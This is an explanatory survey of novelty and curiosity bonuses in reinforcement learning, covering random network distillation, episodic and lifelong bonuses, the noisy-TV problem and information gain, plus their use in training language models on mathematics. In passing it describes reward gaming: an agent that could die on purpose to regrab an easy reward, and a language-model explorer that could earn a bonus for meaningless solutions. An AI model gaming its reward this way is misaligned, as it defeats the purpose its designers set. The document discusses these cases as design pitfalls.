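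Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) adopted the inverse model for their agent in *Never Give Up*. They point out that an agent in a busy city could stand still and keep collecting novelty bonuses from the pedestrians and vehicles. In a test maze whose walls changed colour at every step, their agent learned to explore when its features were trained with an inverse model, but not when they came from an untrained network.

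It is less clear how much the training matters elsewhere. Burda and colleagues report that a forward model usually works as well with features from a random network as with any others, at least for producing a bonus. Inverse models use only two consecutive frames, so they can miss actions whose effects appear later. Lintunen and Machado train the features of their Atari agent to identify actions over several steps. Good features don't help when an action's outcome is random, because the forward model's error then never goes away.

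### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues kept the prediction error but changed what the network has to predict. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it always turns a given frame into the same list of arbitrary numbers. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the frames the agent encounters. The bonus for a frame is the squared difference between the two outputs.

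The predictor's error measures novelty because networks are usually more accurate on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that second digit. The error was smaller when the training set had contained more examples of the second digit. A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target perfectly, and its error would then be zero even on frames it had never seen, but the digit test suggests that ordinary training doesn't go that far.

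RND takes little compute and works with almost any learning algorithm, which helps explain its popularity. Its drawback is that the error has no natural unit, unlike a pseudo-count, which estimates a number of visits and for which theory gives a matching bonus. Lobel and colleagues object that no one can predict how fast an RND error falls with repeated visits, since that depends on the details of training. Burda and colleagues keep the bonus on a steady scale by dividing it by a running estimate of how much the novelty returns vary.

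Their agent's network also has two outputs, called value heads. One predicts the return from the game's score, the other predicts the return from the novelty bonus, and the agent uses their sum. Because a return is a sum of rewards, the designer can split it into these two parts without losing anything, and then treat them differently. Burda and colleagues discount points by a factor of 0.999 per step and novelty by 0.99, and they let only the novelty return continue past the end of a game.

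They argue for this non-episodic return with the example of a player who attempts a tricky jump towards a suspected secret room. If the novelty return stopped at "game over", a failed jump would exclude everything new that the player might still see, and an agent trained that way would avoid the jump. The player actually loses only the time it takes to get back. The return from points does need to stop at "game over", because otherwise the agent could learn to grab an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this in the next game.

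When agents received only the bonus, those with the non-episodic return explored more rooms. This advantage was smaller when agents also received points. Having two heads did not help in itself, since a single head did slightly better when both returns ended with the episode.

### Scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*

In 2018, Burda and colleagues reported that their RND agent averaged 8,152 points on the game. It was the first method to beat the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal memory. The best earlier average among comparable methods was 3,700, from Bellemare and colleagues' agent, although one of that agent's runs consistently reached 6,600. One long RND run visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level and scored 17,500. With a forward-model bonus in otherwise the same set-up, the average was 400, because randomness in the controls left the agent oscillating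 between two rooms.

The agent rarely finished the level because doing so requires saving keys. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key can open any one door. The last room lies behind two locked doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. The novelty behind the final doors is too remote to outweigh those points. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that stretch over a whole level.

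Burda and colleagues also noticed that once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such situations are hard to reach, so the predictor has seen few of them and its error stays high. The non-episodic return may contribute too, since the agent loses little novelty reward by dying. The agent was still maximising the reward its designers had set, and with few points left within reach, most of that reward came from the novelty bonus. The behaviour therefore need not be thrill-seeking for its own sake. Only a test without the bonus could show whether the agent's attraction to these dangers had become independent of it.

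The 2018 scores are now far behind the best. Mhammedi and Cohan set a new record by a wide margin among methods without built-in knowledge of the game. Their method runs many copies of the game at once, and each copy takes random actions for a few steps. The program then resets the copies that have died to the position of the copy with the most points. If several copies tie, it uses the one with the largest RND error. Ties are common because points are so rare in this game, so the error often determines which copy is chosen. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, has no such resets and learns from a single continuous stream of play. In October 2026 it had the best results of any agent of that kind on ten difficult Atari games, with some of its largest gains on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The part of Wayfarer that chooses what to do learns from points alone. An intrinsic reward trains only the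 skills that this part can use, such as crossing into a region that random movement would rarely reach.

### Lifelong and episodic bonuses

The bonuses described so far are lifelong, which means they depend on everything the agent has seen since training began. An episodic bonus depends only on the current episode, so a room the agent has entered a thousand times counts as new again at the start of the next game.

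Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared lifelong and episodic bonuses in a small game where the agent must cross several rooms with lava walls. The bonus depended on how often the agent had stood at each position, and the best possible reward was about 1. When the map was always the same, the average reward was 0.99 with the lifelong bonus and 0.83 with the episodic bonus. With ten maps, the lifelong bonus led to 0.02 and the episodic bonus to 0.78. With a new map in every episode, the lifelong bonus led to 0.00 and the episodic bonus to 0.87. Under a lifelong count, the top left corner earns little bonus after enough episodes, even if the goal on the current map is there.

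Episodic bonuses fail in the opposite situation. Suppose one of M corridors has a reward at its end, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one corridor. Within an episode, all the corridors are equally new, so the agent has no reason to switch and picks the right one with probability 1/M. A lifelong bonus wears off in the corridor the agent has been using, so the others become more attractive. In one such game with a fixed map, agents averaged a reward of 0.96 with the lifelong bonus and 0.10 with the episodic one.

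The choice also depends on what the agent counts. When Henaff and colleagues had the agent count on-screen messages, such as "The door opens!", instead of positions, the lifelong bonus reached 0.99 in the lava rooms even with endless new maps. Opening a door is a good sign on every map, but being at a particular position is not. They conclude that a lifelong bonus works when the things it counts are worth about the same from one episode to the next.

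Several methods combine the two kinds. NovelD, from 2021, uses

bonus = max(0, RND(s′) − c × RND(s)), if this is the first visit to s′ in the episode, and 0 otherwise

RND(s) is the distillation error at s, and c is a constant. The agent earns the bonus for stepping from a familiar state into a less familiar one, and only once per episode, so it can't collect the bonus repeatedly by walking back and forth between them. Never Give Up, the agent of Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, stores the features of every frame in the current episode. It adds up the similarities between the present frame and its nearest neighbours in this memory, treats the sum as a count, and computes a bonus of roughly one over the square root of that count. It then multiplies this bonus by a lifelong factor between 1 and 5 based on the RND error.

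E3B, from 2022, is purely episodic but works where no state repeats. It also takes its features φ from an inverse model, and its bonus is

φ(s)ᵀ [ Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI ]⁻¹ φ(s)

The sum runs over the earlier states of the episode, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The bonus is large when the current state's features point in a direction that the episode has hardly covered. If each state had its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the formula would reduce to 1/(n + λ), where n is the number of earlier visits to the state in the episode. With λ = 0.1, the bonus would be 10 for an unvisited state, 0.91 after one visit and 0.48 after two.

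Henaff and colleagues found that multiplying E3B's bonus by the RND error set a new record across 16 tasks in MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon games, while adding the two gave no meaningful improvement. RND's lifelong bonus shrinks during training, but E3B's episodic bonus resets every episode, so it soon dominates the sum. The product nearly matched RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where E3B alone did poorly, but it did worse than E3B alone in photorealistic houses that changed from one episode to the next.

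A lifelong bonus fades as the agent becomes familiar with its environment, but an episodic bonus does not. In Never Give Up, the lifelong factor that multiplies the episodic bonus can't fall below 1, so the agent has a reason to seek novelty for as long as the designer leaves the bonus on. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore trained the same network to act with several bonus weights, including zero.

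### Most Atari games don't need a bonus

Researchers have given *Montezuma's Revenge* so much attention that results on it can be misleading. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* found that bonuses help on few Atari games other than the hardest, and that they can lower scores on games where exploration isn't the difficulty. Citing this paper, Lobel and colleagues say that exploration methods have arguably been overfitted to *Montezuma's Revenge*.

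Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained R2D2, a much-improved descendant of DQN, for 35 billion frames either without a bonus, with RND, or as part of Never Give Up. The table gives average scores over three runs. The first six games have rare rewards, and the last five have frequent ones.

| Game | No bonus | RND (lifelong) | Never Give Up (both kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
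| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,300 | 10,400 | 10,400 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3.5 | −0.5 | 8,400 |
| *Private Eye* | 32,500 | 19,500 | 100,000 |
| *Venture* | 2,000 | 2,700 | 1,700 |
| *Gravitar* | 13,300 | 15,600 | 14,100 |
| *Solaris* | 6,000 | 4,300 | 4,900 |
| *Pong* | 20.9 | 20.7 | 19.6 |
| *Q\*bert* | 415,600 | 353,500 | 465,800 |
| *Breakout* | 838 | 816 | 533 |
| *Space Invaders* | 35,000 | 54,500 | 44,600 |
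| *Beam Rider* | 111,100 | 85,700 | 68,700 |

The large gains from novelty bonuses are on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*. Elsewhere the effects are small or mixed, and on *Breakout* and *Beam Rider* Never Give Up did much worse than the agent without a bonus. Its median score across all 57 games was about 1,350 per cent of the human level, compared with 1,452 per cent for the agent without a bonus. Even among the hard games, no one kind of bonus is best. Adding the episodic part made no difference on *Montezuma's Revenge*, while on *Pitfall!* a simpler version of Never Give Up scored 15,200 points without the lifelong factor and 9,400 with it. The researchers suggest that many rooms in *Pitfall!* look alike, so RND produces only a small bonus when the agent finds a new one.

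When it learned from the bonus alone, Never Give Up also did better than human players, on average, on the five games with frequent rewards. Staying alive and reaching new places is a decent strategy in most video games, so novelty and points overlap in other games as well as in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Bonuses for language models that reason

Since 2025, researchers have used the same bonuses to train language models on mathematics. In the usual training, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the update makes the correct solutions more likely. Models trained this way tend to settle on a few approaches. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, attach a coin-flip network to a second copy of the model and add a bonus for solutions that pass through rarely seen states. Adding the bonus to DAPO, a widely used training method,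 raised average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems from 42.2 to 44.9 per cent. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses coin-flip counts in searching among possible lines of reasoning.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, argue that the final model should never receive the bonus. A language model starts this training with a great deal of knowledge, and a reward for correct mathematics checks only a small part of it. If pursuing novelty damages the rest, the reward won't reveal or repair the damage.

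They therefore train two models from the same starting point. The first, the explorer, receives

reward = correctness + λ × novelty (if the answer is correct) + length penalty

Correctness is +1 or −1, λ is usually 0.5, and the penalty applies to solutions near the length limit. Novelty is the prediction error from random network distillation (RND). The program averages the explorer's internal activations over the whole solution at three depths of the network, and small predictors learn to match the outputs of fixed random networks on these averages. Wrong answers earn no novelty bonus, because otherwise the explorer could raise its reward by writing unusual but meaningless solutions.

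A filter then discards every solution that is wrong, too long or repetitive, and keeps the shortest remaining one for each problem, up to a total of 500. The second model, the student, learns to imitate these solutions and then trains in the usual way on correctness alone. The researchers can repeat the cycle starting from the student, and can run several explorers in parallel.

Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, averaged 43.4 per cent accuracy over five sets of problems before training and 45.6 after ordinary training with DAPO. Adding the novelty bonus directly to that training gave 45.1. One cycle of explorer and student gave 48.9, compared with 47.3 for ordinary training with four times as many steps. Several explorers and cycles together gave 51.8. The methods ranked in the same order on two other small models. The direct bonus also lowered scores on tests of general abilities, such as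 knowledge and following instructions, to below the model's scores before training, though Punjwani and Goldblum call these drops modest. Both steps after exploration seem to be necessary, since on one competition set, imitating unfiltered solutions or skipping the student's own training gave slightly lower accuracy than plain DAPO.

The harm from the direct bonus conflicts with the gain that Zhang and colleagues found from one. The loss was small, at half a percentage point of accuracy, and the two studies used different models and measures of novelty. Zhang and colleagues also limit their bonus much more. They drop isolated spikes and irrelevant material such as stray program code, and they cap the bonus so that it can never make a wrong answer count in the model's favour. The different results may therefore reflect how carefully each study limited the bonus, rather than whether the final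 model can safely receive one.

Both bonuses mainly widen the range of successful solutions to problems that the model can already sometimes solve. Punjwani and Goldblum's explorer earns novelty only for correct answers, and under Zhang and colleagues' cap, the bonus has no effect when all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, by contrast, the agent needs the bonus most before it has scored at all.

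Punjwani and Goldblum's student never receives a novelty bonus, yet after several cycles its solutions to a competition problem used about 50% more distinct approaches than those of an ordinarily trained model. It did not keep the explorers' varied wording, and variety in wording declined from cycle to cycle. The student learned its variety of approaches by imitating a varied set of correct solutions, so it can produce more approaches without having learned to prefer unfamiliar ones.

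## Noise mistaken for novelty

A novelty bonus should fade as the agent becomes familiar with its environment. Where observations are random, the bonus may never fade, because no amount of experience makes the next observation familiar or predictable. The agent can then keep collecting the bonus while learning nothing. Whether this happens depends on whether the designer rewards novelty, surprise or information gain.

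### Novelty, surprise and information gain

Novelty depends only on how often the agent has seen something before. Suppose a counter on the screen goes up by one at every step. When it reaches 1,001, the agent has never seen that number, so a count-based method gives the full bonus. But an agent that has worked out the rule can predict the number exactly, so it learns nothing from seeing it.

Surprise depends on how improbable an observation was under the agent's model. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define it as

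surprise = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

In practice, surprise bonuses use the squared prediction error, which is equivalent to surprise if the model treats its errors as normally distributed with a fixed spread. A fair coin toss has a surprise of 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). The thousandth toss is as surprising as the first, even though both faces are familiar by then.

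Information gain depends on how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its world works. If the agent gave each possible world w the probability q(w) before the observation and p(w) after it, then

information gain = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w)/q(w)]

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the agent thinks each equally likely. If the coin lands tails, it must be fair, and the agent gains log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit of information. Tails need not be novel, since the agent may have seen it thousands of times on other coins.

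This coin also shows the difference between epistemic uncertainty, which more data removes, and aleatoric uncertainty, which no data removes. Before the first toss, the agent expects heads with probability 0.75, so its expected surprise is 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.31 bits is the expected information gain about which coin it is. The other 0.5 bits is noise, because the coin has a one-in-two chance of being fair and a fair coin has 1 bit of randomness per toss. If the coin is fair, the information gain soon falls to zero but the surprise stays at 1 bit per toss forever, so a bonus for surprise keeps rewarding the agent for tossing it.

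### The noisy-TV problem

The usual example is a television showing static. An agent that earns a bonus for prediction error can stand in front of it indefinitely, because it can never predict the next picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Schmidhuber's first curiosity reward of 1991.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes noise that occurs on its own from noise that the agent can trigger. A flickering wall is the first kind, as are the blocks in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) that change to random colours at every step. The agent has to stay near them to collect a bonus, but an agent with a TV remote can produce a new random picture at any time.

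Features trained with an inverse model also fail when the agent has the remote control. These features tend to leave out a flickering wall, because the flicker gives no clue to what the agent did. But when the agent changes the channel, the change in the picture is the best evidence of that action, so the features have to include something about the picture, which the forward model then fails to predict.

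Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error in a three-dimensional maze, both with and without a television whose channel the agents could change through an extra action. The television drastically slowed learning, even with inverse-model features, although agents sometimes learned to reach the goal eventually.

Game benchmarks can hide this weakness. In the same study, agents that received only the prediction-error bonus, with inverse-model features, outscored random agents in 75 per cent of the Atari games. But a game can contain something that works like a television, such as the random controls that trapped the prediction-error agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

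### Why distillation only partly escapes

Random network distillation avoids some of these problems because the same frame always has the same target, however randomly the frame appeared. Its predictor doesn't have to forecast anything.

Suppose a television has 30 channels, each showing a still picture, and the remote control picks one at random. Each press has a surprise of log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, however often the agent presses the button. After 3,000 presses, the agent has seen each picture about 100 times, so the distillation error is small and the agent has little reason to continue. With static, every picture is new, so the error can stay high.

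Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested both cases in a 30-by-30 grid. In the left half, each cell has a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the right half, every visit produces a new random pattern. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border, and a world model learns to predict the pattern from the agent's position. They scored each bonus by the model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps. A model that guesses grey for every pixel has an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07.

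An agent that received the prediction error as its bonus stopped visiting the learnable half within a few thousand steps. Its model ended with an error of 7.11, so it had learned essentially nothing about that half. Distillation did almost as badly when its input was the random pattern, with an error of 6.84, but reached 2.22 when its input was the agent's position. Random movement reached 2.35. Distillation therefore works if the designer can choose the right input for it, but an agent that learns from a camera usually receives the noise along with everything else.

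In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much time an agent loses to noise it can't influence. Their maze has four rooms, with the start in the top left and the goal in the bottom right. In the bottom-left room, the agent's observation includes a number that changes at random at every step. One agent received a reward for reaching the goal, plus a distillation bonus with half the weight. The other agent was goal-conditioned and received no reward. It learned features that capture which states tend to follow which, and moved towards states whose features resembled the goal's.

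The distillation agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent, even after it had found the goal. The noise lowered its success rate by only about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the other agent. The two agents differ in many other ways, so the noise may not explain the whole difference in time. The distillation agent was also still receiving its bonus, so its continued visits don't show that it would have kept going there without one.

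The researchers also counted how many distinct cells each agent visited, treating different values of the random number as different cells, which raised the total from 121 to 371. The distillation agent visited 91 per cent of them and the goal-conditioned agent 36 per cent, so by the usual measure of exploration, the agent that spent more time on noise looks like the better explorer. In another version of the maze, both agents could move along an extra dimension that had nothing to do with the goal. The distillation agent covered 65 per cent of that space and the goal-conditioned agent 40 per cent. Nothing there was random, so a filter for noise would not have stopped the agents from exploring places that were new and learnable but useless for the task.

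Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, found much greater harm from noise that the agent can trigger. They tested agents with a distillation bonus on three tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. The agents hardly ever completed a task once an action could produce random observations. They received no task reward to draw them away from the noise, which may explain part of the difference from Bastankhah and colleagues' result.

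### Rewarding learning progress

Schmidhuber himself later addressed this problem by rewarding improvement in the model's predictions. The simplest version measures the model's error on an observation, trains the model on it once, then measures the error again and gives the agent the decrease as a bonus. If the error falls from 5 to 4, the agent earns 1. On static, it should earn about nothing.

In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, this version ended with an error of 2.94, far better than the 7.11 from rewarding error itself but worse than the 2.35 from random movement. They blame the measurement, since a single observation gives only a rough estimate of how much the model has improved. The method is also biased, because training on a random picture makes the model slightly better at that picture but not at the next one, so the agent can keep earning a small bonus from static.

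*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes a version called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which addresses both faults. One network predicts the next observation and updates at regular intervals. Another, the error model, learns how large the first network's errors were before its latest update. The bonus is

bonus = expected log error before the update − log error now

Suppose the mean squared error in a corridor was 0.4 before the update and is now 0.2. The bonus is the natural log of 0.4/0.2, or about 0.69. For random black and white pixels, the best possible error is 0.25 before and after the update, so the bonus is zero. The error model averages over many observations, which makes the estimate steadier. The agent also measures the current error on an observation that the network has not yet trained on, so memorising that observation can't lower the measured error.

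*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves that, if the noise is normally distributed and a few other conditions hold, this bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. It calls the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the larger of two bonuses comes with the larger gain.

The most informative test used MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. The table gives average coverage over five runs.

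| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Inverse-model features went from nearly the best result to the worst, as expected when the agent controls the noise. Learning progress lost the least, but its lead over disagreement is uncertain because its coverage varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Without noise, it covered less than disagreement and inverse-model features, probably because a bonus for error rewards the agent as soon as it enters an unknown area, while a bonus for progress rewards it only once the model has started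 to improve there.

In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM reached 1,434 with a wall of flickering pixels and 1,340 when standing idle produced a random photograph, the best results in both conditions. Without noise, an episodic bonus based on the distance between states did best, reaching 1,276. LPM's average over all three conditions was a modest 7.6 per cent above the next method's. The differences were larger on Atari games with the same random photographs. On *Space Invaders*, LPM's score fell by 3.9 per cent when the photographs were added, while the score of the method that did best on the normal game fell to zero.

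### Subtracting the error that will remain

Instead of measuring improvement after each update, an agent can estimate how much of its error is noise and subtract that part. Bhaskara and Wang arrive at this method by asking how much each step improves the model's predictions for everything the agent has seen so far. Checking the whole history at every step would take too much computation, but without discounting most of the terms cancel. Suppose the error on some observation falls from 5 to 3 to 1 over training. The improvements are 2 and 2, and their sum is the first error minus the last. Each visit therefore contributes

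bonus = error now − error at the end of training

An agent can't know its final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it by training on the error that remains after each update. For static, the current error and the critic's estimate both soon come to about 7.07, so the bonus, which is the difference between them, disappears. For a learnable pattern, the estimate falls towards zero, so the agent receives nearly the whole current error as a bonus.

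The method depends on the critic learning faster than the world model. This is plausible because learning that a cell is unpredictable is easier than learning what a predictable cell contains. In the grid, the critic came within 5 per cent of the true noise level after about 400 of the 35,000 steps. The critic also tends to correct its mistakes. If it underestimates the noise in a cell, the bonus there stays high, the agent returns, and the critic gets more data.

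This bonus reduced the final error to 1.86, compared with 1.74 for a version that knew the true noise level from the start. Over the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71 per cent of its time in the learnable half, compared with 95 per cent for the version that knew the noise level. Bhaskara and Wang tested the method only in this grid, where the critic receives the agent's exact position and the noise has a clear border. The critic can't distinguish noise from a pattern that is too complex for the model to learn, so it subtracts the error from both. Bhaskara and Wang see this as an efficient use of a limited model, but it also steers the agent away from patterns that only a larger model could learn.

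*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* introduced an earlier method of this type. Its network predicts both the next observation and how uncertain that prediction is, and the agent subtracts the uncertainty from the error. This is the method that fell from 33.0 to 13.2 per cent in the MountainCar table. In a simpler test with images of digits, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that the method took about 400 steps to stop rewarding random changes, compared with about 150 for learning progress. Until then, it rewarded random changes more than predictable ones. Subtraction protects an agent only once the noise estimate is good, and a deep agent may need a lot of data from the television to learn a good estimate.

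### Disagreement and conditional information gain

Disagreement among several models trained on the same experience can show what an agent has yet to learn. In an unfamiliar room, their predictions differ because each model extrapolates differently. When the agent watches television static, the models all end up predicting the same grey. Their predictions of the next picture are wrong, but they agree, so a bonus for disagreement falls to zero.

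Joseph and colleagues build on this idea to approximate information gain. Their agent plans by imagining 15 steps ahead in a learned model of its world. An ordinary disagreement bonus scores each step separately, so a plan can earn the same bonus again and again by returning to one uncertain corner. The total information gain of a plan, however, is the sum of what each step adds to past experience and to the earlier steps of the same plan. Calculating this exactly is impossible for a deep network. Joseph and colleagues therefore use five models to represent the agent's beliefs and treat the spread of their predictions as a normal distribution. Their bonus, conditional information gain (CIG), is

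bonus at step t = log(disagreement + noise level − overlap with earlier steps)

Suppose the disagreement is 4 at each of two steps and the noise level is 1. The first step earns log 5, or 1.61. The second step also earns 1.61 if the models disagree there about something unrelated. If they disagree in exactly the same way as before, the overlap is 4²/(4 + 1) = 3.2, and the second step earns only log 1.8, or 0.59. The researchers had to simplify the formula further to make it work with so few models, so it is no longer a strict bound on the true information gain.

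The tests of CIG covered twelve tasks, five of which had noise that the agent could trigger. On the three noisy MiniGrid tasks, only agents with CIG or a plain disagreement bonus kept succeeding, and those with CIG succeeded more often. Agents with prediction-error, distillation and episodic bonuses almost never succeeded. In a maze where the agent controls a four-legged robot, CIG's coverage was nearly as high with noise as without it.

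CIG was not always best. On one MiniGrid task without noise, a bonus for visiting the widest possible spread of states led to about twice as many successes as CIG, but this advantage disappeared with noise. On a noisy button puzzle, an episodic bonus combined with disagreement did better than CIG, and better than the same combination did without noise. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for that.

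They also describe disagreement as immune to such noise "by construction". The MountainCar results don't fully support this, since coverage with a disagreement bonus fell from 91 to 61 per cent. The models' predictions of static converge on the same average only after enough training on it. Until then, the bonus rewards disagreement about static like any other disagreement.

An agent can also leave the noise out of its features. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) train features to match each state and action with the states that follow. Static is unrelated to anything that comes later, so encoding it wouldn't improve the matching. The bonus rewards states whose futures the features predict poorly. Their agent covered all of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region, but they didn't compare it with any other method there, so we can't tell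 how hard the test was.

### An alarm and a flashing display

All these experiments depend both on what a bonus rewards and on how well an agent learns to collect it. Viteri and colleagues isolate the first by considering the best possible policy for each reward. In their example, a machine has an alarm that either rings once, at a time the agent can't know in advance, or never rings. With its first action, the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays dark. If the agent plays, it never gets the inspection result, but the display responds to its button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

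An agent that inspects instead of playing loses nothing of value, because the display follows a rule the agent already knows. With a coin and its record of the alarm, it could reproduce everything it would have seen by playing. An agent that plays can't work out what the inspection would have shown, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent. In the worst case, the agent's best guess is no better than a coin toss.

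A count-based bonus nevertheless favours playing. Each observation carries one of the four labels used earlier to illustrate pseudo-counts. After an inspection, nearly every observation has the label 0, which quickly becomes familiar. With a bonus of 1/√N̂, where N̂ is the pseudo-count, an agent that inspects earns at most about 16 over 64 steps. An agent that plays can earn about 23 by spreading its observations over more labels. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection.

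A bonus for surprise has the same effect. Inspecting and playing each have an expected surprise of 2 bits as a first action. One of the bits from inspecting is the answer about the alarm and the other is a random colour, while both bits from playing are noise. After that, the display adds 1 bit each time it lights up and none when it stays dark. Playing is therefore the better choice under this bonus for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

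Information gain favours inspection at the first step, when inspecting gains 1 bit and playing gains nothing. This advantage depends on the agent valuing early information, through either discounting or a fixed number of steps. Over unlimited time without discounting, both choices add up to 2 bits, because an agent that plays still learns about the alarm by listening. With the probabilities in the example, ten silent checks reduce the chance that the alarm will still ring to about 1 in 1,000, and the average uncertainty eventually shrinks to nothing.

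Viteri and colleagues also prove a more general result for settings with finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, where the agent starts by giving every world some probability. In these settings, a policy that yields strictly better evidence always has higher total undiscounted information gain. The result doesn't cover the alarm, which could ring after any of infinitely many delays.

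Some rewards based on beliefs fail even with finitely many worlds. One such reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities at each step. Suppose one policy learns four unknown bits at once, and another learns only three of them, one at a time. The first policy changes the probabilities by a total of 1.875. The second changes them by 1 at each step, or 3 in all, so it gets the higher reward despite learning less. Information gain is higher for the first policy, at 4 bits compared with 3.

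These results describe optimal policies, not the training that leads to them. During training, an agent might try both first actions many times, and the designer could keep everything it observed. The alarm example is also artificial, built so that one choice at the start is permanent. But better training can't correct what the count-based and surprise bonuses reward in this example, because it only brings the agent closer to a policy that skips the inspection.

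## What remains in the value estimates when the bonus stops

An agent trained with a novelty bonus may keep entering unfamiliar rooms after the designer removes the bonus. One possible cause is stored value. The agent's value estimates still include the bonus from training, so its estimate for an unfamiliar room is too high. Another is exploratory behaviour, a way of acting that training built into the policy, such as trying every door. A third is a learned drive, a disposition to seek novelty in new settings that persists without a bonus, even when it reduces task reward.

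Stored value, learned exploratory behaviour and a learned drive for novelty can all lead the agent to take the same action. Stored value declines as the agent revisits places without receiving the bonus. Exploratory behaviour can last as long as it helps the agent find task reward, and a learned drive would last even where it reduces that reward. Testing for either of these requires new settings, while stored value can be detected in familiar ones.

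### How a bonus ends

Many bonuses, such as β/√n, shrink as the visit count n grows, and the value estimate falls after them with a delay. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses for information gain also fade to zero once the agent's uncertainty about its environment's dynamics and rewards is low enough.

The designer can also reduce the bonus to zero while learning continues, either gradually or all at once. *CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) lists three methods that give only the bonus for the first N steps and only the task reward afterwards. The agent then corrects its estimates through visits that no longer earn the bonus, but only for places it still goes to. If the designer instead freezes the agent, by stopping all learning and using it as it is, nothing corrects the estimates.

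Setting the bonus to zero may not remove its effect at once. Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they reuse. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that bonus methods usually compute the bonus when the agent takes a step and save it with that step. The agent therefore keeps learning from bonuses it would no longer receive. If the designer stops the bonus for new steps only, the saved bonuses continue to raise the value estimates until newer steps have replaced the old ones in the buffer.

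### Two rooms

A constructed example shows how much the bonus's ending matters. At a junction, an agent can enter room A, which gives a task reward of 1, or room B, which gives none. Either choice ends the episode. While the bonus was on, the agent learned a value of 2 for B, and the designer now sets the bonus to zero. The agent is greedy, has a learning rate of 0.1, and correctly values A at 1.

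Since B has the higher estimate, the agent enters it, receives nothing, and moves the estimate a tenth of the way to zero, from 2 to 1.8. Further visits lower it to 1.62, 1.46, 1.31, 1.18, 1.06 and 0.96. After seven visits, B ranks below A, and the agent goes to A from then on. It has lost 7 units of task reward. The estimate for B stays at about 0.96 because only another visit could correct it.

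A greedy agent thus corrects an overestimate only until the error stops affecting its choices. The remaining error does no harm as long as the alternatives stay the same. If A's reward later dropped to 0.9 and the agent learned this, it would go back to B once, lower its estimate of B to 0.86, and return to A. An agent that sometimes acted at random would keep visiting B occasionally and slowly remove the remaining error. A bonus that decays with visits leaves a similar error, since the agent stops going to B as soon as its estimate of B falls below 1.

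A frozen agent goes to B forever and loses 1 unit of reward in every episode because one value estimate is outdated. An observer might mistake this for novelty-seeking, but B is by now the room the agent has visited most. Seven visits with learning switched on would be enough to end the behavior.

### A weight shared between rooms

Correcting the value of B in a table changes no other value, but in a network it also changes the values of other rooms and may leave part of the error in them. Suppose the value of B is the sum of a weight shared by every unfamiliar-looking room and a weight that applies to B alone. After training with the bonus, the shared weight is 2 and B's own weight is 0.

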